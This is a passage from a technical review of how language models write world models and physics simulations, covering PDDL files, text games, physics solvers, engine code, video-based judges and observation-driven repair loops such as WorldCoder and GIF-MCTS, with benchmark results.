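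Like the physical scores in ByteSized32, these averages combine two failures, invalid files and inaccurate rules. Dividing 57.6 by 0.723 gives about 80, the average precondition score among files that were valid at the first attempt. Correction made another 16.8% of all files valid but raised the average by only 7.4 points, so the repaired files scored about 44 on average if the others kept their scores. The validator helped DeepSeek-R1 write valid PDDL, but the rules in the repaired files were much less accurate than those in files that were valid from the start.

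Example files had a similar effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two examples, its share of valid files rose from 45.5% to 78.2%, and its score for preconditions rose from 37.4 to 65.6. Among valid files alone, the score rose only from about 82 to 84, so much of the model's apparent weakness in modelling the world was unfamiliarity with the notation.

However, when Hu, Chen and colleagues manually analyzed Claude's files, they found that most errors still came from missing rules, specifically necessary preconditions or effects. Scores improved consistently when they wrote these out in the descriptions, which suggests that working out the rules was itself a difficulty. They also found little sign that GPT-4 had memorized the worlds. When it continued the files from their first 20 tokens, about 4% of its text matched the originals, compared with 47% for collections used in earlier studies.

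Language models were also poor at detecting missing rules. One model that checked generated PDDL files for errors was right in 55% of cases, and its agreement with human judges was only κ = 0.10, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 on the ByteSized32 playthroughs. The models and tasks differ, but errors are easier to see in a playthrough, which can show a banana coming out of a closed fridge. Someone reading the rules has to notice that no condition requires the fridge to be open.

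One response is to make the language model write the conditions separately. In *TESS* (2026), a system that plans tasks for robots and other embodied agents, a language model writes one Python function for each type of action and a second that checks whether the action is possible. A household may contain hundreds of objects but needs far fewer types of action, so the program stays small.

Comparing a file with a single original can count harmless differences as errors, because several sets of rules can describe the same world. For example, a program that lets the robot unlock a door that is already unlocked and open lacks one of the original's preconditions, but the extra action changes nothing. *PDDLCoder* (2026) avoids this problem by testing plans. Its benchmark of 23 worlds leaves even the list of facts to the language model. A generated world model passes if the plans made with it work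 in the original environment, but this test can miss a fault that none of the plans involves.

### Agents that research and test

GPT-4 had to write its ByteSized32 games from memory and received feedback only on program errors. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several language-model agents. A research agent searches the web for details missing from the description, and a developer agent then writes and runs the program. Two testing agents look for faults. One writes small tests of individual functions, and the other plays the simulation, which can reveal that a goal is out of reach or that an action works when it should not. The developer agent then uses their reports to revise the program.

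On the ByteSized32 tasks, the developer received two rounds of such feedback. All the agents used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. When this model wrote each game in a single attempt without tools, 76% of the games ran and 7% of the playthroughs made physical sense. With the full system, these figures rose to 90% and 48%. Hu, Xia and colleagues attribute the improvement in physical sense to the research agent, which supplies everyday facts.

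That explanation remains untested, because they removed the agents one at a time only on a separate set of control tasks. In the same experiment, a single agent with web search and a code interpreter reached only 19%, while generating several programs and choosing among them by vote reached 36% without any research. Web research may well help, but testing and selection probably account for part of the gain.

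The share of winnable games hardly changed, from 13.5% for a single attempt to 14.6% for the full system, a difference of one game if the set again contained 96. Hu, Xia and colleagues say they prioritize human evaluation for this measure because an automatic player agrees with people only to a limited extent.

Violations of the required interface fell from 6.3% to zero over two rounds of refinement. Inconsistencies in the state from one step to the next fell from 19.8% to 7.2% and were the most common remaining fault. In a simulation of an everyday task, such a fault might leave a cup in the cupboard after the player has taken it out.

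On the planning worlds of Text2World, the full system wrote valid files in 93.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% for a single attempt, and its average F1 score was 75.4, compared with 38.5. The score rose because more files were valid. Among valid files alone, the average was about 81 for the full system and 85 for the single attempt. This difference does not show that the rules got worse, because the additional valid files may describe harder worlds.

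Hu, Xia and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,526 records of programs being successfully written, tested and repaired. Within the same system, the share of its games that ran rose from 20% to 28%, and the share that could be won rose from 6.5% to 10.4%. A model can therefore learn some skill at repairing simulations from examples, though this one remained far behind GPT-4.1-mini.

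The next table shows the results on the ByteSized32 tasks. The studies used different evaluations, so the last two columns are safest to compare within a study.

| Who wrote the games | Runnable | Physical sense | Winnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after three rounds | 57% | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, original style, after three rounds | 82% | 15% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, shared library, after refinement | 55% (two rounds) | 15% | 54% |
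| GPT-4.1-mini, one attempt | 76% | 7% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full Agent2World system | 90% | 48% | 15% |

Across these studies, language models became much better at writing programs that run, but they did not improve comparably on the measures in the other two columns. The studies therefore only partly answer the claim by Li and colleagues that everyday dynamics cannot be hand-coded. Small tasks such as heating milk clearly can be hand-coded, since people wrote 32 such games and GPT-4 wrote several dozen more that a person could win. Getting all the conditions right at once is harder.

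### What newer models can do

Models released in 2026 write runnable games almost routinely. In *AgentOdyssey* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each wrote three text games from the same specification, a drowned cathedral city with two places, 14 objects, five characters and one quest. All six games ran for 300 steps without an error. GPT-5.5 needed one round of repair per game and a median of five minutes, while Qwen needed two or three rounds and a median of 18 minutes. A further check was for missing stages in the quest, but passing it did not guarantee that a player could finish the game.

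Larger games are more demanding. In June 2026, *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents on building complete games in a real game engine. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, scored 41.5% overall and 55.3% for core mechanics. Most of the strong agents produced projects that ran, but the requested mechanics and content were often missing or incomplete. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored about 85 out of 100 for building games in *GameAnything* (2026), and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 59. In that benchmark, a critic watched replays and the agent then had an hour to revise its work. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so the gap between their top scores does not measure five months of progress. Both also reward good graphics, which matter little for a simulation of heating milk.

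*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the rules themselves are right. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written descriptions into formal world models with several participants, chance events and hidden information. They had written a reference version for each of nine small games. Of 135 generated versions, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average F1 score for structure was 0.37.

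The most common error was adding states or events that the reference did not contain. Such an addition is wrong if the description rules it out, but it may also be a reasonable choice to model the situation in more detail. Differences in names do not affect the score, but dividing one state into two lowers it. This may help explain why Claude Opus 5 scored 0.17, far below the much older Llama 3.3 70B at 0.47. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the scores do not show the best that either could do.

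The models differed in another way on open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce resources. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed the technical check in all 27 attempts, while the other three each passed in 16 or 17. These situations have no single correct version to compare a simulation with, so Djaffal and colleagues propose that people read each description and mark what a simulation must, may and must not include. They have designed this procedure but not yet carried it out.

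## Can a language model write a simulation with correct physics?

A program can simulate a weight on a spring with the right equations and still get the motion wrong. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, where x is the weight's distance from its resting point and ω, the angular frequency, sets how fast it oscillates. The *explicit Euler method*, the simplest way to turn this into code, advances the motion in steps of length h. Each step computes the new position x' and the new velocity v' from the old values:

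x' = x + hv

v' = v − hω²x

For each unit of mass, the energy is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Inserting the new values gives

E' = ½(v − hω²x)² + ½ω²(x + hv)² = (1 + (ωh)²)E

because the two terms containing xv cancel. Without friction, the energy of a real spring stays constant. In this program it grows by the factor 1 + (ωh)² at every step. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, the factor is 1.01. After one second, or 100 steps, the energy is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times what it should be, and after ten seconds it is about 21,000 times.

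A shorter step reduces the error, but with h = 0.001 seconds the energy still rises by 10% in a second. Reordering the two lines works better. If the program computes the new velocity first and uses it to move the weight, the energy stays within about 5% of its starting value however long the simulation runs, even with the longer step. Both orderings look reasonable to a reader who does not know about this problem.

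### Why ordinary software tests miss wrong physics

The faulty spring program runs without an error, returns finite numbers in the right format and draws a smooth oscillation. If a tester pulls the weight to one side, lets go and compares the first step with the exact solution, the position is off by only 0.5%, which many tests would tolerate. A longer comparison would expose the fault, but it requires an exact solution, and nobody has one for a scarf sliding down a slope.

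In software engineering, an oracle is any way to tell whether an output is right, and the oracle problem is the lack of a reference answer to compare the output with. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) uses the term "oracle gap" for the effect of this problem on simulations, where code can pass every check on its execution and still produce the wrong behaviour.

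Testers therefore rely on partial checks. They can test whether a simulation obeys a general law, such as conservation of energy, or produces a particular outcome the description implies. They can also watch the result themselves or use a model that interprets images to check it.

### Writing the solver

*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether coding agents can write solvers, the transition functions of physical simulations. Its benchmark has 168 tasks drawn from 61 classic computer-graphics papers. The tasks include billiard balls, rising smoke, falling cloth and a rubber tube under pressure.

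For each task, the agent receives a description and a fixed scaffold, which is code that defines the objects, their physical parameters, the camera and the format of the results. The agent writes only the solver. It may use numerical libraries, but not existing physics engines or prepared animations. It therefore has to choose both the equations and the method of stepping them through time, which is where the spring program went wrong.

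The score s for a task is

s = (V + P) / 2 if the solver runs and produces valid output, and s = 0 otherwise.

V stands for visual fidelity. A vision-language model looks at 20 frames of the video and rates the order of events, the response of objects to one another, the characteristic phenomenon and the continuity of the motion. P stands for physical plausibility. A program applies checks, usually three to five per task, to the recorded positions, velocities and forces. It might test whether momentum changes in line with the forces, or how deeply one object sinks into another. The agents knew which quantities to record but not which laws the checks would apply.

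GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.7% over all tasks and Claude Opus 5 scored 46.7%. The other five models scored between 17.1% and 29.3%. The table gives the scores by type of physics, in per cent.

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 49.6 | 48.1 | 35.8 |
| Rigid bodies | 54.8 | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| Plastic and complex materials | 31.2 | 47.9 | 33.9 |
| Elastic solids | 52.6 | 61.9 | 29.5 |
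| Rods and strands | 59.5 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| Cloth and shells | 35.8 | 60.1 | 30.1 |
| Several kinds of physics combined | 51.5 | 34.9 | 28.4 |
| All tasks | 48.7 | 46.7 | 29.3 |

The two leading models have almost the same total score but different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 26 points on rods and strands, and Claude Opus 5 leads by 24 points on cloth. Crashes may explain part of these gaps, because a program that crashes scores zero and each agent tried each task once.

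Much of the difference between strong and weak models comes from solvers that fail to run. GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers produced valid output in 82% of tasks and Claude Opus 5's in 79%, compared with 38% to 54% for the rest. Kimi K2.7 Code submitted a solver for 99% of the tasks, but only 38% produced valid output. The solvers that worked scored an average of about 59 for both leading models and 45 for Kimi (each model's total score divided by its share of valid runs). More than half of the 32-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi therefore comes from programs that failed to run.

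Even when the solvers ran, they often produced poor simulations. With a provisional pass mark of 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 41% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 37%, about half of the tasks in which their solvers ran. In a scene of water rushing past an arch, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's water mostly stayed upstream, while Qwen 3.8 Max produced a spray of separate drops.

Jiang and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for writing each solver and ten minutes for running it. They also told the agents to save a complete version early and make at most two rounds of corrections, because agents without these instructions tended to design a whole engine or adjust parameters endlessly, and might submit nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol took nine minutes on average and Claude Opus 5 took 19, so the instruction to finish early may have mattered more than the time limit. The scores measure quick first attempts at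 simulating phenomena that were once the subject of research papers, not what the same models could achieve with a day of testing and revision.

GPT-5.6 Sol also judged all the videos, including its own. On a sample of 231 videos, its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of human experts (1 would be perfect agreement). The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.62 with each other, on a smaller set of 40. The judge was therefore reasonable overall, but this comparison does not test whether it favoured its own videos. Overrating them by five points out of 100 would account for its entire lead over Claude Opus 5, so the order of the top two is uncertain. A bias of that size would hardly affect the finding that both earned about half the available points.

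Stronger models than these now exist. JuliaHub's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Fable 5 for Physical AI, which performs best?* (2026), a small test from July, includes Claude Fable 5, which WorldSolver left out. Agents had to derive the physics of five systems and simulate them in Dyad, JuliaHub's modelling software. A grader then compared each simulation's trajectories with those of a hidden reference. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.889 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.814, where 1 is a perfect match. Five problems are too few to rank the language models. But GPT-5.6 Sol did much better here than in WorldSolver, probably in part because Dyad compiles and runs the equations, so the agent doesn't have to write a solver.

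The model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out in November, after WorldSolver, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release. WorldSolver's figures therefore probably understate what the best models of December 2026 can do.

### Describing a scene to a physics engine

A physics engine comes with tested solvers, so its user only has to describe the scene. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this easier task. It contains 1,200 examples, each with an instruction in plain English and a working program for the Genesis engine. Of these, 1,000 are for training and 200 for testing.

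Experts wrote 436 *physical assertions*, checkable statements about a simulation's outcome, for the 200 test instructions without seeing any program. A script checks each assertion against the positions and velocities inside the engine, so errors in interpreting images can't affect the result. The experts' own programs pass 98.6% of the assertions.

One instruction is to simulate a ball bouncing on a trampoline. Its assertion requires the first bounce to reach between 0.6 and 0.95 of the drop height. Without air resistance, a ball dropped from height H lands with speed √(2gH), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The *coefficient of restitution* e is the fraction of this speed that the ball keeps when it bounces. The ball leaves with speed e√(2gH) and rises to e²H, so e² must be between 0.6 and 0.95, and e between about 0.77 and 0.97.

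The range is wide because the instruction does not specify how bouncy the ball is, and finding a precise value would require measurements. The assertion still rules out serious mistakes. One faulty program in the training material set e to 1.4, which sends the ball to 1.96 times its starting height on the first bounce and higher on each later bounce.

Among the general-purpose models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing 23.8% of the assertions. GPT-4o passed 21.6% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 19.7%. A program that crashes fails all its assertions, which lowers the scores further. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

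Xie and colleagues also built a team of three agents, all based on an open model with 32 billion parameters. The first writes a program. If it crashes, the second tries to repair it, up to three times. Once it runs, the third adjusts physical parameters such as stiffness and bounciness. The resulting programs passed 70.6% of the assertions.

The researchers applied conservation checks only to programs that ran, to separate wrong physics from crashes. The checks covered 102 test scenes with solid objects and mechanisms. In collisions, total momentum could change by at most 5%. In free fall, the measured acceleration had to be within 5% of g. For a block sliding down a slope of angle θ with friction coefficient μ, the acceleration had to be within 5% of g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

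| System | Assertions passed | Conservation checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.8% | 35.3% |
| One trained model | 32.1% | 42.2% |
| Three agents without training | 30.4% | not given |
| Three trained agents | 70.6% | 81.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's working programs failed nearly two thirds of the conservation checks, even though the engine supplied the solver. A wrong mass, force or time step is enough to spoil a simulation.

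Xie and colleagues credit the success of their team of agents to targeted correction. Removing the repairing agent lowered the pass rate to 52.8%, and removing the adjusting agent lowered it to 59.8%. Training mattered more, since the untrained team's pass rate was only 30.4%. Three rounds of correction raised a single trained model's score on a separate 100-point scale for working code and appearance only from 37.5 to 41.0, while the team scored 67.2.

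The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favours the team, because the team was trained on 1,000 Genesis programs while the general models had only the manual. To keep the test fair, the researchers wrote 80 of the 200 test instructions from scratch and derived the other 120 from scenarios excluded from training.

Testing a model on a second physics engine can help separate its knowledge of physics from its knowledge of one engine's commands. For 120 of the test instructions, the researchers wrote equivalent programs and assertions for MuJoCo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 20.1% of the MuJoCo assertions, a slightly smaller share than with Genesis. MuJoCo has been available since 2012 and Genesis only since December 2024, so Genesis's newness is unlikely to be the main reason the model scored low on it.

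The specialised team, trained only on Genesis, scored 66.3 out of 100 on the scale for code and appearance when it wrote for Genesis, but 41.2 on the same tasks in MuJoCo. The researchers then trained it on 250 examples that match Genesis commands with MuJoCo commands but contain no new scenes, and its MuJoCo score rose to 58.3. About two thirds of the drop in score had therefore come from unfamiliar commands. After this training, the team passed 63.4% of the MuJoCo assertions.

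Using a simulator's commands correctly can be a serious obstacle for a language model. Chrono, an engine for simulating machines and vehicles, has more than 18,000 functions, variables and other named elements, and its developers have renamed many of them. In *ChronoLLM*, Wang, Negrut and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to write a simulation of a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another. The script mixed old and new names and called functions that do not exist. It also set the hinges at the wrong angle for the intended motion, so correcting the names would not have fixed the simulation.

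After fine-tuning on Chrono material, the same model wrote a script that ran. A comment in the script gives the time step as 0.001 seconds, but the code uses 0.01. The pendulum swings with either time step, and a user who trusts the comment will think the step is ten times smaller than it is.

Fine-tuning also raised the similarity of GPT-4o-mini's scripts to reference scripts from 0.61 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model that judged the scripts using both the reference script and the documentation rated them 41.8 before fine-tuning and 68.0 after. With the documentation alone, it rated them 43.2 before and 38.0 after. The fine-tuned model had learned to write scripts like those in the reference set, but these scores don't show whether its physics improved, because none of them measures the motion itself.

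### Judging a simulation by watching it

A simulation's physics can also be checked from a video of it, which, unlike assertions and conservation checks, doesn't require access to the numbers inside the simulation and so works for programs that store their data in unusual ways. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimuScene, a benchmark that uses this method. It has 334 test scenarios from five areas of physics. In one, a charged particle spirals up the inside of a dome. A language model writes Python code for an animation of the scenario. A vision-language model then watches the video and answers several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the particle slows down as it climbs. The animation passes only if every answer is yes.

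In the test, ten models from 2025 each made eight attempts per scenario. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average pass rate for its animations, 21.5%, although 99.7% of its programs ran. GPT-5 averaged 20.5%, but at least one of its eight attempts passed in 59.9% of the scenarios, so it could often produce a suitable animation but not reliably.

Wang and colleagues make clear that a program can pass their test without correct numbers. They test whether the motion looks plausible and matches the description, and some descriptions are physically impossible. In one of their examples, a ball rolls horizontally off a ramp 1.2 metres high and travels for 1.6 seconds before landing. A real ball would land after half a second, so a program that followed the description would have the wrong gravity.

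The researchers also used the video judgements for training. They first fine-tuned models on successful animations, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for each animation that passed. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 4.4% after the first stage and to 11.1% after the second. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of scenarios with at least one success in eight attempts rose from 30.5% to 43.1% and then to 72.2%.

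Part of this gain came from the programs producing a playable video more often. To isolate the rest of the gain, Wang and colleagues looked only at attempts in which all three versions of the larger model produced a playable video. Among these, about 23% passed before training, 24% after fine-tuning and 44% after reinforcement learning, so the visual reward also improved what the animations showed.

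A model trained this way might learn to produce animations that the judge wrongly accepts. To guard against this, the researchers used three other vision-language models for training and checked the smaller model's results by hand. People accepted 15.8% of its final animations, more than the judge did, so the judge's scores had not overstated the improvement.

With the video, the judge agreed with people on 87.8% of 2,136 animations. Agreement fell to 69.1% when it read only the code. It was then too strict more often than too lenient, rejecting 499 of the 765 animations that people had accepted. Even with the video, it sometimes confused one object with another or misjudged how something moved.

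Shende and Camburn have the system that writes the simulation make this kind of judgement. Their method, perceptual self-reflection, runs the program, captures eight frames and shows them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a list of criteria for that scene. If the frames meet too few criteria, the system decides whether the chosen parameters or the code is at fault and revises accordingly. It can repeat this up to ten times. An animation costs about 20 cents.

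Some faults are easy to see this way. When Claude wrote a simulation of electromagnetic waves in a single attempt, the picture turned into a checkerboard pattern, a typical sign of numerical instability. Its simulation of flow past an obstacle lacked the swirling wake that should form downstream. The versions written with visual feedback showed smooth waves and a proper wake.

In a preliminary test of seven scenarios, the full system averaged a rating of 91% for physical accuracy, and six of the seven scenarios reached the 85% target. But the ratings came from the same validator that had guided the revisions, so they show mainly that the system could produce simulations that this validator rated highly. The researchers took their main figure for unaided code, a success rate of about 40%, from a 2023 study of GPT-4 on different problems. The visual examples are better evidence for the idea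 than these percentages.

Eight frames can also be too few to check fast motion. Spread over ten seconds of the spring's motion, they would be more than two full oscillations apart and could not show whether the frequency was right. Slow changes are difficult to detect for a different reason, and the validator at first classified a simulation of warm and salty water gradually mixing as static.

### What each kind of check catches

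A simulation can look right on video even when its underlying data are wrong. In WorldSolver, GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5 for appearance and 73.7 for physics. The balls did not overlap, but the change in their total momentum did not match the outside forces the solver recorded. The error may lie in the recorded forces rather than the motion, since the check uses both. Qwen 3.8 Max's falling cloth had a clearer fault. It draped convincingly over an obstacle in the video, but the data showed that parts of the cloth had turned inside out and passed through the obstacle.

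Video judges also understate large differences. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's PhysCodeBench videos at 3.6 out of 5 and that of the specialised team's at 4.4, although the team passed more than twice as many conservation checks. With the shorter step of 0.001 seconds, for example, the spring swings only 5% too far after one second, which a viewer would hardly notice, but its energy is 10% too high, which a check with a 5% tolerance would catch.

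Conservation checks can pass a simulation in which the required event never happens. One WorldSolver task requires a wind turbine to start spinning and leave a spiral of smoke behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol's turbine barely moved, yet it received a perfect physical score because the checks compared forces with changes in motion, and both were close to zero. A program that always returned the previous state unchanged would also satisfy many conservation laws. Another task requires a stone arch to remain standing. GLM-5.3's arch collapsed and Kimi's stood, but their physical scores were nearly identical because no check tested whether the arch stood.

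A conservation check also has to fit the system. Systems with friction or soft materials lose mechanical energy, as do many chemical processes, so a correct simulation of them must not conserve it. Shende and Camburn's validator tested for constant energy, so it marked down a correct simulation of reacting chemicals. For fluids and soft bodies, Xie and colleagues require only that energy never rises, that motion remains bounded and that objects do not overlap. Many wrong simulations would also meet these weaker conditions.

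Assertions can require the event itself, such as a turbine reaching a certain speed, but they cover only what their writers thought to include. The trampoline test, for example, does not depend on gravity, because g cancels when the height of the bounce is divided by the height of the drop. A ball that fell as slowly as on the Moon would pass if it bounced to 0.8 of its starting height, although the free-fall check would reject it. Assertions also take work to prepare. PhysCodeBench has about two for each test scene, and experts wrote and reviewed every one.

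The checks miss different errors, so how a benchmark combines them affects which simulations pass. WorldSolver averages the appearance and physics scores, so a nearly motionless turbine with a perfect physics score needs only 20 points for appearance to reach the provisional pass mark of 60. Setting a separate minimum for each score would prevent a high one from making up for a low one.

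## How is a generated simulation corrected against observations?

Conservation laws and assertions can reject many wrong simulations, but they rarely show which rule is at fault. A recording of the real system allows a more specific test. Each recorded step contains a state, an action and the state that followed. A short script can give the program the same state and action, then compare its prediction with what happened:

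```python
for state, action, actual in recording:
    predicted = f(state, action)
    if predicted != actual:
        mismatches.append((state, action, predicted, actual))
```

Suppose the recording shows someone reaching for the milk before opening the fridge. The faulty kitchen program, which lets milk pass through a closed fridge door, predicts that the milk is in the person's hand, but in the recording it is still in the fridge. The language model receives its program and this wrong prediction and writes a new version. The script then replays the whole recording, because a repair can break a rule that used to work. The loop ends when the program predicts every step correctly or the budget for calls to the language model runs out.

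Both papers that proposed code world models in 2024 use this loop, but with different sources for the recording and different methods for choosing which program to revise.

### Learning by acting

WorldCoder, the agent built by Tang and colleagues, records its own observations. It starts without a world model, takes at least ten actions, and then has GPT-4 write one as a program. The program receives the state as a list of objects, each with a name, a position and sometimes further properties, such as whether a door is locked. The goal is a sentence in plain English. Once GPT-4 has written the program, a planner chooses most of the actions (5% remain random), and GPT-4 revises the program whenever the program violates one of two requirements.

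One requirement is that the program must explain the data. For every recorded step, with reward r and a marker d for whether the episode ended, the transition function T and the reward function R must satisfy

T(s, a) = s' and R(s, a, s') = (r, d)

If an agent has only turned on the spot, a program in which only turning has any effect can meet this requirement. But a planner can't find a route to the goal in such a program, so the agent would have to act randomly. Tang and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call optimism under uncertainty. The program must predict that at least one sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a step that ends the episode with a positive reward. If there is no such sequence, GPT-4 has to invent rules that create one without contradicting the data.

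In one test, the agent had to pick up a box behind a locked door, and there was a key to open the door. Its early random actions showed only that it could turn. To make the goal reachable, GPT-4 added a rule to the program for walking forward that ignored the locked door. When the agent followed the resulting plan, the door stopped it, so GPT-4 added a rule that locked doors block the way. GPT-4 then guessed that the agent picks things up by standing on them. When the agent failed to step onto the key, GPT-4 corrected the rule so that the agent picks up whatever is in front of it. Later the agent failed to pick up the box while holding the key, so the next version of the program let it carry only one thing at a time.

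WorldCoder learned the task in at most 100 actions, but failed without the optimism requirement. PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning with neural networks, had not learned the task after 300 million actions.

Optimism helps because a plan made with an optimistic program has only two possible outcomes. Either it works, or some step turns out differently from the prediction and so reveals an error. Tang and colleagues derive a limit on the number of actions from this. Let D be the largest number of actions needed to get from one state to another. Let K be the largest possible number of observations that each rule out some program that all the others allow. A failed plan takes at most D actions and adds one such observation, so there can be at most K failures before a success, and the agent reaches the goal within

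D × (K + 1)

actions. With D = 20 and K = 9, that is 200. Random exploration can need exponentially more. The proof assumes a deterministic world, a perfect planner and a language model that always finds a program meeting both requirements. K could also be enormous for programs in a language as flexible as Python. The result therefore explains why the method works, but it does not predict how fast it will be in practice.

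In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working program from 50 actions for about $15. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Sokoban was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, which gave WorldCoder a large advantage, but that knowledge was not enough to play well. ReAct, an agent in which a language model reasons in text before each move, solved only 15% of basic levels.

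Tang and colleagues tested transfer on a series of five small grid worlds. WorldCoder kept its program from one world to the next. The second world introduced keys and doors, so the agent had to experiment with them before it could extend the program. The third had the same objects but a new goal, "open the door", which the agent could pursue without learning anything more about how the world works. A new goal has no reward function yet, so GPT-4 has to write one, and the optimism requirement exposes a reward function that makes the goal unreachable. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a new reward function without this check, the agent struggled with new goals.

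ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, required a program of more than 250 lines. The agent typically needed about 20 exploratory steps to complete a task for the first time. Later episodes led to small corrections, such as adding the rules that the agent cannot take things out of a closed container or cool food in a closed fridge. The faulty kitchen program lacked the first of these rules. To make these long tasks manageable, Tang and colleagues gave the planner partial credit for states whose descriptions shared words with the goal. Even with this help, the agent completed none of the tasks without the optimism requirement.

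### Choosing which program to revise

Each revision produces another program, so the agent must choose which one to revise next. The program that explains the most data may be a poor choice, because further revisions may not improve it. Earlier research had suggested that, for the same amount of compute, a language model does better by starting over each time than by revising. But Tang and colleagues found that revision could produce programs of more than 150 lines, provided that the system chose well which one to revise.

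They make this choice by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing attempts among options with unknown chances of success. For each program, the system keeps a probability distribution over the chance that the next revision will be perfect. It draws one random number from each distribution and revises the program with the highest number. A new program starts with the distribution

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h))

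where h is the share of recorded steps that the program explains and C sets how much this share counts. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α / (α + β). With C = 5, the value Tang and colleagues used, a program that explains 80% of the steps starts with Beta(5, 2) and a mean of 0.71. One that explains 50% starts with Beta(3.5, 3.5) and a mean of 0.5. If these are the only two programs, the weaker one still gets the higher number in about 19% of draws.

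Each failed revision adds 1 to β. After three failures, the better program has a Beta(5, 5) distribution with a mean of 0.5, the same mean as the weaker program, which the system has not yet tried to revise. The system concentrates on promising programs but gradually turns to others when it makes no progress. It stops after 50 revisions if it has not found a perfect program.

Later repair methods use other selection rules. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) notes that Thompson sampling and several newer search methods choose using test scores and search statistics. Its system, CodeTriage, also uses the content of each proposed edit.

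### Searching a tree of programs

Dainese and colleagues' method, GIF-MCTS ("Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search"), works from a fixed recording and a written description of the environment. It arranges programs in a tree, and the language model can create a new program from an existing one in three ways.

- *Generate* keeps the opening lines of a program and writes the rest afresh. The part it keeps grows by two lines at each level of the tree, so the search can compare different continuations of the same opening.
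- *Improve* shows the language model the whole program and one wrong prediction, and asks it to explain the error before rewriting the code.
- *Fix* shows it a program that crashed, along with the error message. It allows up to three attempts in a row.

To choose the next step, the search adds a bonus for neglected options to the estimated value v of each one:

v + 0.1 × √(ln N / (n + 1))

N is the number of visits to the current program, and n is the number of new programs that the same type of action has already produced from it. After ten visits, the bonus is 0.15 for a type of action not yet used there and 0.07 for one used four times. The search gives a program that crashes a temporary value of 0.99, which falls to zero if the repairs fail. If the program started with the normal value of zero, the search would abandon it even if it had only a small typing error.

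The value of a program that runs is its accuracy on the N recorded steps. A hat marks the program's predictions, and each bracket is 1 if the prediction matches and 0 otherwise:

A = (1/N) Σ (⅓[s' = ŝ'] + ⅓[r = r̂] + ⅓[d = d̂])

The next state, the reward and the end signal therefore count equally. A program can score 0.67 without ever predicting the next state correctly.

Dainese and colleagues tested the method on their Code World Models Benchmark, which has 18 control environments. In six, the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, while the other twelve have continuous actions, such as applying forces to a robot's joints. Most recordings contain five episodes of random actions and five of somewhat better play, each at most 100 steps long. The researchers measured accuracy on the same recorded steps they used to correct the programs.

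They also let a planner act with each finished program and measured its *return*, the total reward it collected in the real environment. They normalized the return as

(R_program − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

so that 0 means no better than random actions and 1 means as good as the same planner using the true environment as its world model.

The table shows their results and later ones from *Agent2World*, in which Hu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini. The WorldCoder rows show only how well its method of choosing programs works, because it received the fixed recording instead of exploring.

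| Language model and method | Discrete: accuracy | Discrete: return | Continuous: accuracy | Continuous: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B, GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, one attempt | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
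| GPT-4.1-mini, WorldCoder | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Agent2World | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

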